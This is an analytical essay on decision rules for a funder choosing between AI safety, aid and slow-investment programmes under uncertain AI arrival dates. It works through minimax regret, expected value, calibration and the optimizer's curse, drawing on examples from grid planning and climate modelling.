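The 57% depends on which sets of probabilities the analysts chose to try, so it isn't the probability that the four-upgrade package is cheapest. For example, if the funder tries every value of p from 0 to 100% in the three-programme table, safety has the highest expected value in 56% of cases and slow investment in 36%. If the funder tries only values from 10% to 50%, slow investment is best in 64% of cases and safety in 16%.

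NESO adopted a different method in its *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026). Planners choose between shortlisted electricity networks by cost-benefit analysis, using a single pathway for future supply and demand. They can then vary assumptions such as construction costs, and may test the chosen network against other pathways if the plan's governing bodies think it appropriate. With only one pathway, minimax regret and expected value always pick the same network, so the choice of pathway now matters more than the choice of rule.

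Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) accepted this approach on condition that NESO submits a framework for testing sensitivities by the end of 2027, a year before the first plan is due. The plan covers 25 years, but NESO will revise it every three years. Only some projects will move into delivery each time, and the others will wait for reassessment.

### Faster emission cuts

Climate economists use regret to deal with disagreement between models. Their integrated assessment models combine an economic forecast with a simple climate model to estimate the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. In a review of how researchers handle uncertainty in this field, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) says maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. Researchers have applied minimax regret to emissions policy and to investment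 in agricultural research, which, like the funder's slow programme, takes a long time to produce results.

Minimax regret is less conservative than maximin but can still be very cautious. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five economic and population scenarios, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of climate damage. They found the best emissions policy for each model, tested all 100 policies in all 100 models, and ranked the policies by their largest regret in any model.

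The minimax-regret policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. The policy that Rennels and colleagues calculated to have the highest expected welfare if all 100 models are equally likely reaches zero nearly 30 years later. Under the minimax-regret policy, warming peaks at 2.2°C on average and at 2.6°C in the worst model. Across all the policies and models they tested, the average peak was 2.6°C and the highest was 5°C.

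Minimax regret favours fast emissions cuts here because emitting too much is much worse than emitting too little. When a policy emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount, the average regret was about four times as high, and the largest regret about 15 times as high, as when it emitted 500 billion tonnes less than the ideal. The highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

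It isn't clear how much of the 30-year difference comes from the rule itself. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the lowest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. They take this as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on the kind of regret used. But minimising average regret with equal weights is the same as maximising expected welfare with equal weights, so this policy should have matched the slower, expected-welfare one. The lowest-regret policies, however, had to come from the 100 candidates, while the expected-welfare policy could follow any feasible path. When both rules choose from the 100 candidates, their policies reach zero in 2050 and differ mainly in how soon emissions turn negative afterwards.

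The results also depend on the choice of models, which included five estimates of damage but only two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, both from the same earlier model. These versions differed in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon dioxide than the world emits. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this limit. With a wider range of costs, fast cuts would have had more chances to produce high regret. The main finding held under a higher discount rate, but the policies were fixed in advance, so nobody could adjust them after learning more about the climate.

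### What carries over to AI arrival dates

The network planners measure every option in pounds and can check their models against a working power system. Climate damage is harder to estimate, but the 100 models were at least built from published components. A funder choosing between causes has no tested model of what AI safety work achieves and no agreed way to compare it with preventing malaria.

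Minimax regret requires that comparison. If the funder can pay for only one programme, raising both of safety's payoffs by more than 12.5% changes the choice from aid to safety, and people comparing such different causes could easily disagree by more than that. Expected value has the same weakness, so this isn't a reason to prefer either rule. But a funder who avoids forecasts to be objective still depends on judgements that are at least as uncertain.

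A foundation's list of scenarios is also easier to skew. A government panel reviews the capacity planners' work every year, while a foundation's arrival dates may come from whoever writes the board paper. Checking only the earliest and latest dates isn't enough, since a programme may do best at a date in between. If the funder adds an arrival in 2045, when slow investment is worth 150 and the other payoffs are the same as in 2070, the minimax-regret choice changes from aid to slow investment. The board should ask which dates determine the answer, and whether it would still accept that answer without one of them.

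NESO's use of a single pathway doesn't transfer to AI. A government can partly decide its pathway, because it can choose where it wants power stations and use planning rules and subsidies to get them built there. A foundation that plans for transformative AI in 2035 has almost no effect on when the technology arrives.

The climate result also does not show that a cautious funder should prepare for the earliest date. Fast emission cuts did well because delay cost much more than haste in the models. The difference is smaller in the three-programme table, where the largest regret is 90 for a funder who bets on a late arrival and 60 for one who bets on an early arrival. In Cook's spending model, betting on an early arrival has the larger regret, so minimax regret favours the schedule built for the later date.

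## How much each rule loses when the forecast is wrong

Suppose the funder with the three-programme table again accepts a 60% probability of early arrival. A well-calibrated forecaster with the same evidence might have given 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The table shows how much expected value the funder loses in each case, compared with choosing the programme that is best at the forecaster's probability.

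| Rule and allocation | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: all safety | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret: 25% safety, 75% aid | 15.75 | 0.75 | 9.75 | 21.75 |
| Maximin: all aid | 11 | 0 | 13 | 29 |
| Minimax regret with a range of 30–70%: 53% safety, 47% aid | 21.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

In the first row, the loss depends less on the size of the error than on whether the error crosses a break-even point. A forecast 20 points too low causes no loss, because safety is the best programme at both 60% and 80%. A forecast 20 points too high causes a loss of 3, and one 40 points too high causes a loss of 30.

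*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey of ways to measure calibration, describes a general version of this loss as the payoff people lose by trusting miscalibrated forecasts instead of using them optimally. It also proves that acting on forecasts as if they were correct is the best strategy for every decision if and only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

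### Insurance against an overestimate

The other three allocations all move some money from safety to aid, which protects the funder against having overestimated p. Each 10% of the budget moved to aid increases the loss by 1.3 units if 60% was right and reduces it by 1.9 if 20% was right. If the funder thinks the right figure is either 60% or 20%, moving money to aid reduces the average loss only when 20% has at least a 41% chance of being right.

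Moving money from safety to aid as insurance increases the loss if the forecast put AI too late. If the correct figure is 80%, aid loses 29, the minimax-regret split loses 21.75, and safety loses nothing. Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly erred in this direction, which is a reason for a funder whose forecast is 60% to move less money to aid.

The same record gives a funder who starts from Ord's 20% a reason to hedge more. At 20%, expected value puts everything into slow investment, which loses 30 if the right figure is 60% and 60 if it is 80%. Minimax regret and maximin don't use the forecast, so their losses are still the ones in the table. The minimax-regret split loses 15.75 more than expected value if the forecast was right, and over 38 less if the right figure was 80%.

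Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, measured a similar trade-off on real data. In one test, a model forecast the daily number of users of a bicycle-sharing scheme, and a planner chose between three staffing levels. Acting directly on the forecasts scored 0.474 on average, and a more cautious rule scored 0.463. Kiyani and colleagues then changed the outcomes to hurt the direct strategy as much as possible without breaking the model's calibration guarantee. The direct strategy fell to 0.393, while the cautious rule scored 0.412. The cautious rule therefore scored 0.011 lower on the original data and 0.019 higher in the worst case, so it would do better on average only if the worst case had at least a 37% chance. Because the researchers constructed that worst case, the test doesn't show how often anything like it would happen.

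Protecting against a wrong forecast gives up much less expected value when returns diminish. With the square-root returns used earlier, maximising expected value already splits the budget between all three programmes. The best achievable totals are between about 92 and 103, and the losses from a wrong forecast are much smaller.

| Rule, with square-root returns | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
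| Expected value | 9.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Minimax regret | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

Minimax regret now gives up less than 1% of the achievable total if the forecast is right, and halves the loss if the correct figure is 20%. The choice between these two rules therefore matters much less for a large foundation whose grants have sharply diminishing returns.

### Correcting the forecast before using it

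A defender of expected value can reply that the funder in the first row used the forecast carelessly. The funder should have corrected it for any known bias and widened it to allow for unknown errors before maximising expected value.

Correcting the 60% forecast changes the funder's choice only if it lowers p below 43.75%. At 50%, safety is still ahead of aid, 60 to 55, but at 40%, aid is ahead, 55 to 52. A funder who trusts the forecast only to within about 10 points therefore doesn't need to settle on an exact correction.

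Expected value depends only on the average of the probabilities the funder considers possible, so uncertainty about the correction doesn't by itself justify a hedge. If the four figures in the first table are equally likely, their average is 50%, and safety has the lowest average loss at 8.25, compared with 10.6 for the 53/47 split, 12 for minimax regret and 13.25 for aid.

Widening the forecast around the same median can't reverse the choice either. At 60%, the median falls before the end of 2031, so spreading the dates moves the probability of arrival by then towards 50% but not below it. To get under 43.75%, the funder has to believe the median itself is too early. Widening could matter more for a funder at 20%, because it raises p, and slow investment is no longer the best programme once p passes about 36%.

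Correcting for bias is straightforward with a long record. Analysts collect the occasions when a forecaster gave a probability between, say, 50% and 70%, count how often the event happened, and use that frequency in place of the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when forecasts are calibrated on average within each such group, acting on the group's average gives the best worst-case result. They also prove that people can safely act on the original forecasts if these are right on average within each set of forecasts that leads to the same choice, which is a weaker condition than full calibration. The funder has three such sets: forecasts below about 36%, those above 43.75%, and those in between.

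Nobody can check how well calibrated a forecast of transformative AI's arrival is, so the funder has to borrow a correction from shorter-term questions. A correction learned from AI test scores could fail for the arrival date, and a similar problem arose in medicine. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) fitted a model to predict deaths after brain injury. It was well calibrated across all patients but much less so for those who had been short of oxygen. For some treatment decisions about that group, using the model was worse than not using it at all.

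Rothblum and Yona also find the cut-off for acting that minimises the largest regret when a forecast may be wrong by up to a known amount in either direction. This cut-off differs from the ordinary break-even point only when the stakes are lopsided enough. For a choice between safety and aid, it stays at the break-even point of 43.75% as long as the forecast can be off by no more than 43.75 points. A funder whose forecast is 60% and who can pay for only one programme should therefore choose safety, even if the forecast could be 40 points too high.

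If safety's early payoff were 1,000 instead of 100, the ordinary cut-off would be about 3.6%. Allowing for an error of up to 5 percentage points would lower it to about 2.1%, because missing the chance to do that much good is far worse than wasting a grant. But allowing for too much error can also lose a lot of benefit, as the cautious cut-off did when Rothblum and Yona trained their model on plenty of data but still assumed large errors.

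### The optimizer's curse

The funder's payoffs are estimates too. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less value than they estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose three programmes are equally good and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average, because the programme ranked first is usually one the analysts overrated. With ten programmes, the highest estimate will be 1.54 too high on average.

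*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best one. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

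The bias is smaller when the programmes really differ, but not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, they originally gave an average disappointment of 0.22, which they corrected to 0.54 in 2007. People in that case still choose the best option 73% of the time.

If each of the funder's three estimates had an error of about 15 units, the leading programme would on average appear about 13 units better than the second even if all three were equally good. That is as large as safety's lead over aid at 60%. Forecast errors add to the problem. Overestimating p by 10 points adds 8 units to safety and takes 7 from slow investment, and underestimating it does the reverse, so one of the two always looks better than it is. Smith and Winkler note that errors in opposite directions should increase the disappointment, while errors that affect every option alike reduce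 it.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior guess, made before the analysis, and to rank the options by the result. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, this gives

corrected value = a × estimate + (1 − a) × prior guess, where a = 1/(1 + (error spread ÷ true spread)²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the prior guess, and pulls the least reliable ones furthest. Suppose the funder's prior guess for any programme is 50, and true values typically vary by about 20. If aid's estimate has an error of 5, *a* is 0.94 and aid's value falls only from 55 to 54.7. If safety's estimate has an error of 20, *a* is 0.5 and safety's value falls from 68 to 59. Safety stays ahead, but would fall behind aid if its error were above about 34.

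GiveWell makes a similar adjustment for deworming. It multiplies the estimated benefits by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to companies' online experiments, where the versions chosen for launch often look better than they are. A company with hundreds of past experiments can estimate the prior from its own results, which a funder of AI safety work can't do.

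Ben-Haim objects that people may have no basis for the probability distributions that the correction requires. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had the same worry about which prior to use. The prior matters here because a guess of 30 instead of 50 would lower the corrected estimates to 49 for safety and about 53.5 for aid, reversing the choice. Ben-Haim proposes info-gap analysis instead, which measures robustness as (estimate − requirement) ÷ error. By that measure, aid is more robust for requirements below about 51, and safety is more robust for higher ones. A funder who uses this method to avoid an arbitrary prior therefore still has to justify the requirement they choose.

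### Consistency over time

The main theoretical argument for expected value comes from Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some state, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Rules based on the worst case over a range of probabilities can break this principle.

Suppose a board is sure that AI has a one-third chance of arriving in 2030, but has no idea how the other two thirds divide between 2050 and 2070. Grant A does 10 units of good if AI arrives in 2030, and Grant B does 10 if it arrives in 2050. The lowest expected value is 3.3 for A and 0 for B, so the worst-case rule selects A. Suppose the board has also already paid for a fund that does 10 units of good if AI arrives in 2070. A's lowest expected value with the fund is still 3.3, but B's rises to 6.7 because B and the fund together do 10 units of good whether AI arrives in 2050 or 2070,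 so the rule now selects B.

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that such choices look reasonable until people have to act on them over time. Suppose new evidence rules out 2070, making the fund worthless. A board that sticks to its plan gives B the grant if it bought the fund and A the grant if it didn't, even though the purchase no longer affects anything. A board that reconsiders gives A the grant, abandoning its plan for a predictable reason. If it foresaw this, it would pay to avoid the news, as in the earlier coin example. A board with a single probability for each date would not face this problem.

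Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed one version of the worst-case rule. By this test, a choice is rational if the person wouldn't regret it after seeing an analysis of it. Most trustees would probably be embarrassed to learn that their grant depended on money they had already lost.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that these results come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when people don't know the probabilities. That seems a fair defence of refusing information, since a board that knows it will abandon a good plan after reading a report has some reason not to read it. But AI forecasts change every few months, and a funder that reviews its budget each year can't ignore them for long.

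Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude Savage's minimax regret from their critique. The fund adds the same amount to both grants at every date, so it can't change their regrets. But minimax regret over a range of probabilities can still lead to a predictable reversal. If B were worth 11 instead of 10 and the board could fund only one grant, the rule would select B at first and A once 2070 was ruled out.

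### Whether precise probabilities are justified

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that consistency isn't enough to make beliefs rational. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. They also ask what probability a person should give to the claim that all "cydophines" are "abordites" without knowing what either word means. The person could pick 72.3% and stay consistent, but Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pretend to know the probability.

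Their political example is closer to the funder's problem. A government is considering war against a country that may soon have nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree about how likely that is. If the government would decide differently at 90% than at 20%, Gilboa and colleagues think it is irrational to pick 90% and act as if it were known. They admit that the worst-case rule breaks the sure-thing principle, which they call "eminently rational", and conclude that some decisions have no perfectly rational answer.

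Dominitz and Manski make a similar complaint about statistics. They apply Manski's phrase "incredible certitude" to researchers who choose a prior for missing survey answers with little credible basis for it.

These objections are weaker when the decision needs only a rough probability. The funder has to defend only the claim that p is above 43.75%, not the choice of 60% over 55%. The objections are stronger when the evidence is compatible with probabilities on both sides of a break-even point, as the range of 10% to 50% is. A funder who then chooses slow investment because their best guess is 30% should admit that someone equally well informed could have chosen safety. The worst-case rule has the same problem, since equally well-informed people could choose different ends for its range.

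### When each rule does best

Expected value does best when the corrected probability is clearly on one side of a break-even point. Making many grants doesn't protect a foundation from a bad forecast if every grant relies on the same arrival date. If a foundation chooses fifty grants using a 60% probability of early arrival and the right figure is 20%, it will have overestimated that probability for all fifty.

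Minimax regret is better at limiting the largest loss, especially if the board can rule out extreme probabilities. If the probability is between 20% and 80%, the minimax regret split is 37.5% safety and 62.5% aid, which loses at most 18.1, compared with 30 for all safety. A narrower range gives more protection if the true probability falls within it, but less if it doesn't. The 53/47 split loses at most 9.8 within its range, but 21.1 if the probability is just ten points outside it.

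Maximin suits a funder who must deliver some minimum whatever happens. It also does best in this table when p falls between the two break-even points, but only by coincidence. Info-gap analysis needs a similar minimum, set for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Robust decision making is most useful when the funder can hold money back and will learn enough to redirect it before AI arrives.
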